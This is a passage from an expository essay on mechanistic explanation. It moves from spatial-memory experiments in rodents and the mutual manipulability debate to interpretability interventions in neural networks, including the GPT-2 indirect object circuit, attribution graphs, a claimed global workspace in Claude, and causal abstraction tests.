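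Two groups exposed this weakness in 1995. David Bannerman, Morris and colleagues trained rats to find a platform in one pool, then gave them AP5 and moved them to a pool in a different room. The earlier training almost completely removed the drug's effect, even though the rats had to learn a new location. Training on a non-spatial version of the task did not protect them. Deborah Saucier and Donald Cain used a different NMDA blocker and found that non-spatial training was enough. The groups disagreed about which experience a rat needs, but in both studies rats learned a location while a drug blocked their NMDA receptors. The drug in the 1986 experiment might have disrupted something rats need when they first meet the task, such as working out that the pool has a platform and that landmarks will lead to it.

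Finding out where the drug acted required a more precise intervention. In 1996 Joe Tsien, Patricio Huerta and Susumu Tonegawa bred mice that lost the gene for an essential part of the NMDA receptor only in the main cells of CA1, one region of the hippocampus, and only some weeks after birth. Synapses in CA1 no longer showed long-term potentiation, but those in a neighbouring region still did. The mice were poor at learning the hidden platform's location but normal on non-spatial tasks. In a companion paper, Thomas McHugh and colleagues showed that the same deletion also altered the mice's place cells. These cells still preferred certain locations, but each responded over a wider area, and cells that preferred overlapping areas fired together less reliably.

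Many people took this as strong support for the whole account. But the deletion was permanent, so the mice had weeks to adapt before testing. Researchers later found that the deletion also spread to the cortex as mice of this line aged. In 2012 Bannerman and colleagues used new mice that lacked the receptor in much of CA1 and in the dentate gyrus, another hippocampal region, but kept it in the cortex. These mice learned to find the hidden platform as well as ordinary mice did.

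The mice did choose the wrong beacon more often than ordinary mice when two identical beacons stood in the pool and only one marked the platform, even though other evidence showed that they knew where the platform was. Bannerman's group concluded that the receptors these mice lacked help an animal use what it knows to choose between competing responses, and are not essential for storing the location. On that reading, the 1996 result was real but researchers had misdescribed the phenomenon. "Learning the water maze" covers several abilities, and an intervention can lower the score by affecting any of them.

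None of these experiments had triggered a memory by activating the cells. In 2012 Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues in Tonegawa's laboratory engineered mice so that dentate gyrus cells active during a chosen period made a light-sensitive channel. This labelling was on while the mice received electric shocks in one chamber. Later the experimenters shone light on the labelled cells in a different chamber, where the mice had no reason to be afraid, and the mice froze. Light did not have this effect in mice whose labelled cells had been active in a chamber they had never associated with shocks, even if they had received shocks elsewhere. The freezing therefore probably depended on which hippocampal cells were stimulated.

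Freezing shows that a mouse fears a place, but not that it could find its way there. The light also made the labelled cells fire together, which they would not normally do while a mouse explores. Nick Robinson, Michael Häusser and colleagues addressed both points in 2020. They let mice run through a virtual corridor to a spot where licking brought a reward, and identified place cells that responded to particular locations. They then used light aimed at single cells to stimulate a few of those that responded to the reward spot. This made the mice more likely to lick as if they had reached it.

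By 2020, experiments had provided good evidence that place cells influence what an animal does in a familiar place, but the claim that NMDA receptors in CA1 store locations had less support than it seemed to have in 1996.

### Mutual manipulability

Craver's 2007 book turned this way of combining experiments into a general condition for constitutive relevance, the relation that makes a part of a system a component of the mechanism for a given phenomenon. He calls it mutual manipulability. A part's activity is relevant to a system's behaviour if

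1. the part belongs to the system;
2. in the conditions that matter for the explanation, some change to the part's activity changes the system's behaviour;
3. in those conditions, some change to the system's behaviour changes the part's activity.

In the original version, the changes in the last two clauses are ideal interventions in Woodward's sense. Place cells are good candidates for meeting all three clauses, because they are inside the mouse, stimulating them changes where it licks, and getting it to run down the corridor changes their firing. The second clause is meant to exclude by-products such as blood flow. The third helps to exclude background conditions. For example, a protein might keep nerve cells alive by working at a steady rate whatever the mouse was doing. Removing it would stop the mouse navigating, but getting the mouse to navigate would not change the protein's activity.

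Craver adds that a part is irrelevant if one can neither change the behaviour by manipulating the part nor change the part by manipulating the behaviour. This rule doesn't settle cases where manipulation works in only one direction. Performing a task changes blood flow, for example, but Craver still excludes blood flow because one can't change the performance by manipulating it. Baumgartner and Casini use passages like this to argue that Craver needs his condition for being a component to be necessary as well as sufficient, since otherwise it can identify components but can't exclude anything. Craver and colleagues insist that he only ever offered it as sufficient. The wording of the condition supports them, although Craver seems to treat it as necessary when he excludes blood flow.

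### Whether anyone can intervene on a whole

A more serious objection concerns the third clause. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nobody can make an ideal intervention on a system's behaviour with respect to the parts that make up that behaviour. Their example is the mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and the tissue collapses. The folding consists of these events, so it can't change unless at least one of them does.

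Anything that causes the leaves to fold must therefore also cause a change in the cells. A touch could do this by causing the folding, which then affects the cells, or by affecting the cells, which then cause the folding. Either way, a whole and its part would be cause and effect, which most mechanists think impossible. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated the reason by pointing out that saying a whole sentence doesn't cause you to say its first half. The only other possibility is that the touch causes the folding and the cell changes by separate routes, but then it isn't an ideal intervention on the folding, because it affects the cells by a route that bypasses the folding.

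Nothing could ever satisfy the condition of mutual manipulability, so if it is necessary for being a component, no mechanism has any components. If it is only sufficient, the result is less absurd but hardly more useful, because the condition would never identify a component.

Bert Leuridan's solution is to accept that parts and wholes cause each other. Woodward has suggested relaxing the definition of an intervention, so that a change to a whole may also change what the whole consists of. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the third clause can then be satisfied, but that parts and wholes again count as causes of each other. To prevent this, they would also require that it be possible to change a cause strictly before its effect changes. The folding and the cell changes overlap in time, so they would not meet this requirement.

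This saves the condition from contradiction but weakens it as evidence. If every touch acts on the leaf and the cells separately, the two might change together only because they share a cause, as a barometer reading and a storm do. Baumgartner and Gebharter propose looking for other causes of the folding to see whether any of them leaves the cells unchanged, just as one can move a barometer's needle without affecting the weather. If nobody finds a way to fold the leaf without changing the cells, the best explanation is that the cell changes make up the folding. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, describe a later version, the No De-Coupling account, in which constitution explains why nobody can separate the whole from its components.

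Such a conclusion is always open to revision, since there could be a cause that nobody has tried. Much laboratory work also doesn't reach its conclusions this way. Morris's group, for example, did not look for a way to make rats navigate without changing their brains. Baumgartner and Gebharter acknowledge that they haven't shown that scientists use the idea of a component in their sense.

### Components as causal intermediaries

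Craver and colleagues agree that nobody can intervene on a whole with respect to its parts, but deny that experimenters try to. An experimenter who touches the worm's head is changing an input, not intervening on the worm's reversing. The touch makes ALML fire, the firing affects other neurons, and eventually the worm moves backwards. Each step is an ordinary cause of a later one, and "reversing in response to touch" names the whole process from touch to movement. On their view, a component is anything that lies causally between the input and the output. Harinen's *Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018) had already applied a similar idea to Craver's condition.

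In this version, the inhibition experiment tests whether the input can still produce the output without the part. Stimulation tests whether the part can affect the output, and recording tests whether the input affects the part while it produces the output. Mutual manipulability becomes evidence that a part is a component, and no longer has to be what makes the part a component. Other evidence can also help establish whether a part is a component. For example, anatomy may show that two cells have no connection, and timing may show that one event comes too late to contribute to another.

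Craver and colleagues also require the activities in the different experiments to be of the same kind and to overlap in strength. Suppose that a touch makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes a second. Reporting that touch "activates" the neuron and that "activating" it makes the worm turn would use one filler term for two different activities, which makes two unconnected results look like one chain. Craver and colleagues concede that they can't yet say in general what counts as the same kind of activity.

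Baumgartner and Casini reply that the new account loses what made the old one distinctive, because if components are steps in a causal chain, explaining a behaviour by its components is just a kind of causal explanation. The new condition also doesn't support any conclusion about a part that fails it. This second problem matters more in practice, because researchers often want to know which parts they can leave out. But the old condition would have let them find out only through interventions that both sides now consider impossible.

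Another objection is that a part could pass every test and still never carry the signal. Baumgartner and Casini prove this with a set of equations, and their example can be restated for the worm using three sets of background conditions. In the first, a neuron is active with or without touch, and the worm can't reverse without it, so silencing it prevents the reversal. In the second, stimulating the neuron is enough to make the worm reverse. In the third, touch activates the neuron, but the reversal depends entirely on another one. All three experiments succeed and the activity is the same in each, yet there are no conditions in which touch affects the movement through the neuron.

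This counts against the claim that the tests are sufficient as Craver and colleagues state them. It also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the background conditions the same, block the other routes from input to output, and check whether the input still makes a difference. Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard test of this kind.

Parts that matter because they stay the same are harder to classify. A bicycle's bottom bracket holds the spindle that joins the two pedal arms. Removing the bracket makes pedalling useless, but pedalling does not change it, and "stimulating" it can't make the bicycle go. Craver and colleagues still count it as a component because it is part of the event that connects pedalling to motion. Baumgartner and Casini object that the bracket can't be causally between pedalling and motion if pedalling has no effect on it. If whatever enables the process counts as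 a component, so do gravity and the friction of the road. Requiring components to be parts of the bicycle could exclude them. Craver and colleagues dropped that requirement as unnecessary, but it looks worth restoring, at least for systems with clear boundaries.

The dispute also concerns what causation is. Craver and colleagues think that a cause must be linked to its effect by a continuous productive process, and they acknowledge that inhibition is difficult for views like theirs. At the NMDA receptor, for example, depolarisation lets calcium into the cell by removing the magnesium that was keeping it out, not by pushing the calcium in. Depolarisation still counts as a cause under Woodward's test, because preventing it would keep the calcium out.

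Whichever theory of components is right, the evidence on spatial memory mostly falls short of the demand for matching activities and stable conditions. O'Keefe's rats moved about on a platform, Morris's swam, and Liu's mice froze in a box while light activated their cells in an unnatural pattern. Robinson and colleagues came closest with the virtual corridor, where they recorded from place cells and stimulated them in the same animals during the same task, but exciting the cells could not show whether the mice needed them. The evidence on the NMDA receptor is less complete. Researchers can block or delete the receptor, but they would also have to open just those receptors that open when an animal learns one location, at the right moments, and see whether the animal then remembers a place it has never visited.

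## Evidence from intervention in neural networks

A researcher who changes something inside a neural network has the full control that Woodward's ideal intervention requires. She also avoids some problems of animal experiments, where a drug can spread to the wrong place or a mouse can adapt for weeks before the test. But she can still choose an unsuitable new value or misread the result.

Interventions can provide evidence that a network uses the information it holds. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* draws on theories of representation in which a pattern of activation represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that is relevant to the task, and can misrepresent the feature. Linear probes test only whether the pattern carries the information.

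### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes the contribution of one part of a network or replaces it with an uninformative value. It resembles silencing a worm's touch neuron to see whether the worm still backs away when touched. But later layers still need a number as input, so researchers must choose among several possible replacements.

Suppose one number could summarise an attention head's output, and it is 9 when a sentence repeats a name and 11 when it doesn't. Zero ablation replaces this number with 0. Later layers don't normally receive 0 from this head, so the change may disrupt calculations unrelated to repeated names, much as a lesion may cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area. Mean ablation always supplies the average, which is 10 if both sorts of sentence are equally common. Resample ablation supplies the head's output for some other input, so later layers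 receive a 9 or an 11 unrelated to the current sentence. Mean and resample ablation keep whatever the head contributes to every sentence and remove only what varies between sentences.

Removing neurons one at a time can be uninformative, because a feature may involve many neurons that each take part in other features. Millière and Buckner describe iterative nullspace projection, a method that removes one kind of information instead. Researchers train a linear probe to detect, say, whether a noun is plural, and delete from the activations the direction the probe relies on. They then train a new probe on what is left and repeat the process, since several directions may carry the same information. If the network now performs worse, it was probably using that information. In 2021 Ravfogel and colleagues also flipped the information, so that the language model BERT treated a word as inside a relative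 clause when it was outside, or the reverse. The model's errors in matching verbs to subjects changed in the direction linguistic theory predicts.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, researchers run a model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is" twice, once normally and once with a single activation replaced by the one saved from the France run. If the answer moves from Berlin towards Paris, the patched part carries information that affects the answer.

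Researchers often score a patch by the difference between two logits, here those for "Paris" and "Berlin". Suppose this difference is 3 in the clean run (France), −1 in the corrupted run (Germany) and 2 in the patched run. The patch has restored

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4

or 75% of the difference. Another measure would give another percentage. If no other token had a chance, the probability of "Paris" would be about 95% in the clean run, 27% in the corrupted run and 88% in the patched run, so by that measure the same patch restores about 90% of what the corruption took away.

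Patching a clean value into a corrupted run resembles stimulating a neuron without touching the worm. It is less artificial than an electric current because the part takes the patched value on some input. The closest of the animal experiments is the one that used light to reactivate the place cells for a reward spot. Copying a corrupted value into a clean run is resample ablation, which resembles silencing. The two methods can give different results. For example, if either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one doesn't remove it.

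An attention head's output normally reaches every later part of the network. Path patching changes only what chosen parts receive from it, as if a physiologist could alter a neuron's signal to one neighbour without altering its signal to the others. Researchers can therefore test one route from input to output while leaving the rest unchanged.

Steering adds a multiple of some direction to an activation, so that h becomes h + αd. It is the closest analogue to driving a neuron with a current. As with a strong current, a large α can push the network into a state that no input would produce, and its behavior in that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works.

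### A circuit for indirect objects

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues reported the most studied circuit in a language model, found in GPT-2 small. The phenomenon is the model's ability to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the other name by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3% of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task but reports a lower accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it requires the right name to have the highest logit of any token.

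A simple procedure that would work here is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, and they sort those 26 into seven classes.

| Heads | Where they look | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | From the word after the first "John" back to that "John" | Record which word came before |
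| Duplicate token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Induction | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | From the last word to the second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
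| Negative name mover | From the last word to the names | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Varies from head to head | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, as Darden's biologists did from the finished protein. They used path patching to replace what each head sends directly to the logits with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names. For three heads, this greatly reduced the logit difference. On average, 59% of these heads' attention went to the indirect object, which suggested that they copy the name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the three heads, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

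They then looked for heads that influence the name movers, and found the four S-inhibition heads. "Inhibition" could easily have remained a filler term, because these heads might make the name movers avoid the name "John" or avoid the position where it first occurs. Wang and colleagues separated the two possibilities by patching the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads. Altering the position information produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Substituting a different repeated name in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The earlier heads therefore mostly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name.

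Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their account. They skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They also studied only the attention heads, although the model could not do the task at all when they removed the neurons in every layer after the first.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also tested the whole circuit's faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the full network's behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated. They used mean ablation, replacing each ablated head's output with its average over sentences that follow the same template but contain three different names. An ablated head therefore still passes on information about the sentence's grammar, but not about which name occurs twice. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the full model's value.

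A faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. If a network has two separate routes to the answer and either is enough, a circuit containing only one of them is still perfectly faithful. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to keep behaving alike when researchers remove the same heads from both. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close. But a search for the sets that separated them most found gaps in logit difference as large as 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference.

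Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary heads. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal that head's contribution. Every head passed, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. But it was also easier to prove incomplete, because removing a whole class of heads damaged it far more than it damaged the full model. Here too, a close fit can hide missing parts, because leaving out heads that lower the score can offset leaving out heads that raise it.

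Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting repeats, it should do worse when both names occur twice. They tested this by adding a sentence about Mary's good day between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. This result supports the proposed circuit, though Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about it.

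On sentences of this type, the name mover heads copy the indirect object to the output. Attention patterns, the heads' parameters and interventions all support this claim, which is enough evidence to call it a how-actually account. The 26-head circuit as a whole is only a how-plausibly account, because it failed the hardest test of completeness and leaves out the neurons.

### Backup heads and self-repair

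Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they ablated all the name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. Of the eight backup heads they identified, four had behaved much like name movers before the ablation. The others had behaved differently, for example by attending equally to both names.

GPT-2's backup heads take over within a single run, without any learning, so a faster intervention would not prevent the compensation, as it might when one kidney grows to make up for the loss of the other. Wang and colleagues suggested that the compensation comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so trains the network to work without them. Tom McGrath and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), found the same kind of compensation in a language model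 trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant because other parts may compensate for its loss, which is called self-repair. Path patching found the name mover heads where ablation would have missed them. It changed only what the name movers sent to the logits and held the other heads at their usual values, so those heads couldn't compensate. But path patching can't show how the model would behave without the part. Researchers therefore need different experiments to find what normally produces the answer and to find how to switch the behaviour off.

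### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% faithfulness score also depends on how it is measured. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. In their own tests of the indirect object circuit, resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating heads at every word, instead of only at the words where the circuit doesn't use them, also lowered the score. Ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads raised it. The combination that best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described gave a median well over 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

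A circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. If one calculates a percentage for each sentence first, the scores are 200% and 80%, which average 140%. Wang and colleagues took the averages first. Miller and colleagues calculated the percentages sentence by sentence and got substantially higher scores. Some single sentences scored tens of thousands of per cent, probably because the full model's own difference was close to zero there. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but often not on individual sentences, and a mechanism for this behaviour ought to match it on both.

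Miller and colleagues don't conclude that one ablation is correct. Before GPT-2 can select Mary or John, some part of the model must determine that the next word should be a name. Zero ablation removes that part's contribution, so a circuit must include the part to count as faithful. Mean ablation leaves the contribution in place and tests only the selection between names. The two ablations therefore test explanations of different phenomena, and a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher says which phenomenon the circuit is meant to explain.

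Automated methods that pick out a circuit by estimating the effect of patching each connection can also give unstable results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues treated one leading method as a statistical estimator and reran it with resampled inputs, paraphrased prompts and different settings. The circuits it returned varied a great deal. A circuit from one run of such a method is a how-possibly account, however high its score, until other runs produce roughly the same one.

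### Patches that work through dormant pathways

Patching a whole attention head changes all the information it carries, so researchers often patch along a single direction in activation space. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that this can produce the expected change in output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

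A network with three hidden units shows how. It receives a number x and should output x, which it computes as 2B + C. Unit A holds x but doesn't affect the output. Unit B is 0 for every input, so the output normally comes entirely from unit C, which holds x. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from a run on x = 5, but only along the direction that mixes A and B equally. A is 1 in the first run and 5 in the second, while B is 0 in both. The patch splits the difference of 4 equally between A and B, adding 2 to each. B is now 2 and C is still 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

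Neither A nor B contributes anything in normal operation, because A is disconnected and B is dormant. The patch looks like a complete success because it gives exactly the same output as the other run, but it does this by using the variation in A to activate B. This is much like the imagined worm neuron that passes every experimental test but never carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues reported real examples, one on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small and another on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. The danger is greatest when researchers use training to find the direction with the largest effect, because such a search will find a dormant pathway if one is available.

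Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They also argued that the GPT-2 examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first point seems right, within limits. A network that spreads a feature over many neurons may well include some that don't affect later layers, so a direction with a disconnected part isn't necessarily the wrong one. But the patch in the three-unit network misleads even though that network needs no training. Patching A or B alone changes nothing there, so testing the pieces separately would at least reveal a problem. A successful patch along one trained direction supports only a how-possibly account of what the direction does, unless the researcher has made such a check or has independent evidence that the pathway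 is active on ordinary inputs.

### Attribution graphs

GPT-2 small was small even by the standards of 2022. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which present a method for tracing circuits in much larger models and apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models.

The method replaces the model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features people can often interpret. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the neurons compute from the activations, not the activations themselves. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. When a transcoder replaced the neurons in an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token matched the original model's only about half the time.

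The researchers therefore build a separate version for each prompt. They copy the attention weights from the original model's run and add corrections for the transcoder's errors, so that the output exactly matches the original's. With the attention fixed, they can calculate the direct effect of one feature on another as a simple product. They draw the features as a graph, with the effects as arrows, then discard the weak effects and group similar features by hand. Because the corrections guarantee that the outputs match, the match is not evidence that the graph is correct.

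The evidence comes from interventions on the original model. One prompt calls for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and inserted California features from another prompt, combining silencing and stimulation in one experiment. The model then answered "Sacramento". Its own later layers produced this answer, so the result doesn't depend on how accurately the substitute represents those layers.

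The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. The indirect object circuit has almost the opposite gaps, since it explains where the heads attend but leaves out the neurons. An attribution graph by itself is a how-possibly account, though more tightly constrained than most because it starts from the model's own activations. Once interventions have confirmed its main steps, it becomes a how-plausibly account of how the model handles that prompt. The step through Texas has stronger support than that. For the other three-quarters or so of the prompts, the researchers have no account at any of these levels.

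### A global workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues made the more ambitious claim, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that Claude has something similar to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel and outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the processors. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the contrast with a person who can observe her plan about where to go shopping but not the brain circuits that adjust her posture. Darden would recognise Gurnee and colleagues' strategy of borrowing a mechanism schema from one field and looking for parts that would fill it in another.

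They started from the idea that people can put the contents of the workspace into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. For each layer they measured how a tiny change in the activations would alter those at the final layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J, and the lens is

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

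where h is an activation, "norm" is a rescaling step, and W converts final-layer activations into logits. Every token in the vocabulary thereby gets its own direction at every layer. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space.

A lens built this way should find directions that affect the model's output, so it isn't very surprising that exchanging "soccer" for "rugby" in the model's J-space changes its reported thought to rugby. The results are more interesting for words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the activation pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The answer changed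 from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, exchanges produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model works out the animal first and uses it to get the number. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contained a little of the answer "8", both exchanges should start to work at the same depth.

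Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They found directions for the hidden concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space explained only about 10 to 15% of the variation. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they held the relevant J-space values fixed, so that the concept could not re-enter the J-space, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%.

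Some of what the model does bypasses the J-space. While Sonnet 4.5 was working on a passage in Spanish, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They also ablated the ten strongest J-space directions at each word. The most severe version of this ablation reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step almost to zero but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working.

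At Anthropic's invitation, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues wrote *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. The sign of conscious access they most wanted to see was ignition, the brain's all-or-nothing response to a stimulus at the threshold of awareness. They suggested gradually varying the strength of an input to see whether the J-space switches on suddenly.

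Gurnee and colleagues partly met this request with further analyses, which the commentators discuss in additions to their first draft. They fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend. From about a third of the way through the network, they were close to the activations for one country or the other. The commentators still find it unclear whether the model's capacity limits resemble those of the human workspace. They also note that the model largely lacks the recurrent activity that sustains the brain's workspace.

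Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments with colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda reports that the core claims held up. Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and English words for hidden steps affected its answers in other languages. The team did not replicate the poetry and arithmetic results, and he thinks experimental error or a weaker model may be the reason. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step. So the model may never work out "France" on the way to "Paris", and may instead add a general Frenchness to the idea of a capital city. The timing result counts against this explanation in Claude, but nobody has ruled it out in Qwen.

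The paper makes two claims, which are not equally well supported. One is that Claude models hold unspoken intermediate concepts in J-space directions and use them to reach some of their answers. For the tasks tested, the evidence comes close to what a how-actually account needs, because the experiments changed the concepts both ways, compared them with the rest of the activation and tested the most obvious alternative explanation. But this claim is about which variables the model uses, and as Nanda points out, the lens shows little about how the model computes them.

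The other claim is that these concepts make up a global workspace. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the model has the theory's full architecture, and they acknowledge that they have no evidence of separate modules outside the J-space. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two colleagues point out in the commentary that this makes it hard to say what broadcasting would be. In the traditional theory, it means sending information to every module. Without known modules, "broadcast" is partly a filler term for wide influence on later computation. Exchanging one concept did affect several operations. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, could change the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 operations, such exchanges produced the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. The workspace is a how-possibly account of the whole architecture, with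 good evidence for some of its parts.

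## Tests of a complete proposed algorithm

A network that adds three numbers, a, b and c, might add a and b first and then c, or add b and c first and then a. Suppose one hidden unit holds the intermediate sum in either case. Ablating that unit ruins the answer in both networks, and so does ablating any input. Both networks give the same answer for any three numbers. So neither their outputs nor a list of the parts they need shows which order a given network uses.

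The faithfulness score for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small doesn't test the descriptions of what each head does. Wang and colleagues got 87% by keeping 26 attention heads and ablating the rest. The score depends only on which heads they kept, so it would still be 87% if the descriptions of the name movers and the S-inhibition heads were swapped. Their evidence for the descriptions came from separate experiments on one class of heads at a time. To test a whole algorithm, researchers have to state what each part computes and derive predictions from that.

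### Mapping a model onto a mechanism

Kaplan and Craver's test of whether a model explains a phenomenon or only redescribes it, which they proposed in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), requires "a plausible mapping" between the model and the mechanism. One of their cases is the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of how people coordinate their hands. People who move their two index fingers out of phase tend to switch to moving them in phase as they speed up. The model describes this with

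dφ/dt = −p sin φ − 2q sin 2φ

where φ is the phase difference between the fingers, and q falls relative to p as the movement gets faster. The out-of-phase pattern, φ = 180°, is stable only while q is more than a quarter of p, so the model gives a sudden switch at that point. But φ describes the fingers, and nothing in the equation stands for a nerve cell or a muscle. Until somebody can say what p and q correspond to in the body, the equation is a precise description of the switch and not a constitutive explanation of it.

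The requirement only separates models that describe a phenomenon from models that also give some information about what produces it, as Siegel and Craver (2023) explain in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*. A model can meet it without including every detail of the mechanism.

An algorithm with five variables (a, b, c, an intermediate sum and the output) can therefore satisfy the requirement for a network of a thousand neurons. One variable may correspond to hundreds of neurons, and many neurons may not correspond to any variable. But the intermediate sum must correspond to something in the network that depends on a and b, and affects the output, in the way the algorithm specifies.

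### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a mathematical version of this kind of mapping. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops it into a general theory that also covers activation patching, steering and sparse autoencoders. The theory starts from the fact that a network and an algorithm are both causal models. Millière and Buckner (2024) note in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that one can write any algorithm as a causal model, with a variable for each quantity and an arrow wherever the algorithm uses one quantity to calculate another.

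A map then translates each state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. Roughly, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if a researcher gets the same values whether she changes the network and then translates the outcome, or translates first and then makes the matching change in the algorithm. In a strict version, each variable also has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups.

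Nobody can try every change to a large network, so researchers test a sample with interchange interventions. These are activation patches for which the algorithm gives an exact predicted output. For example, an algorithm might first compute S = a + b and then add c. On the inputs (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9. Running the algorithm on (1, 2, 3) with the S from (4, 5, 6) gives 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3), replaces the activation that supposedly holds S with the one from (4, 5, 6), and checks whether the network also outputs 12.

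That test can't distinguish the two orders of addition. If the copied unit actually holds b + c, its value in the second run is 11, and adding the 1 from the first run also makes 12. A different pair of inputs distinguishes the two orders.

| What the copied unit holds | Output on (1, 2, 3) with the unit from (4, 5, 6) | Output on (1, 2, 3) with the unit from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
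| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

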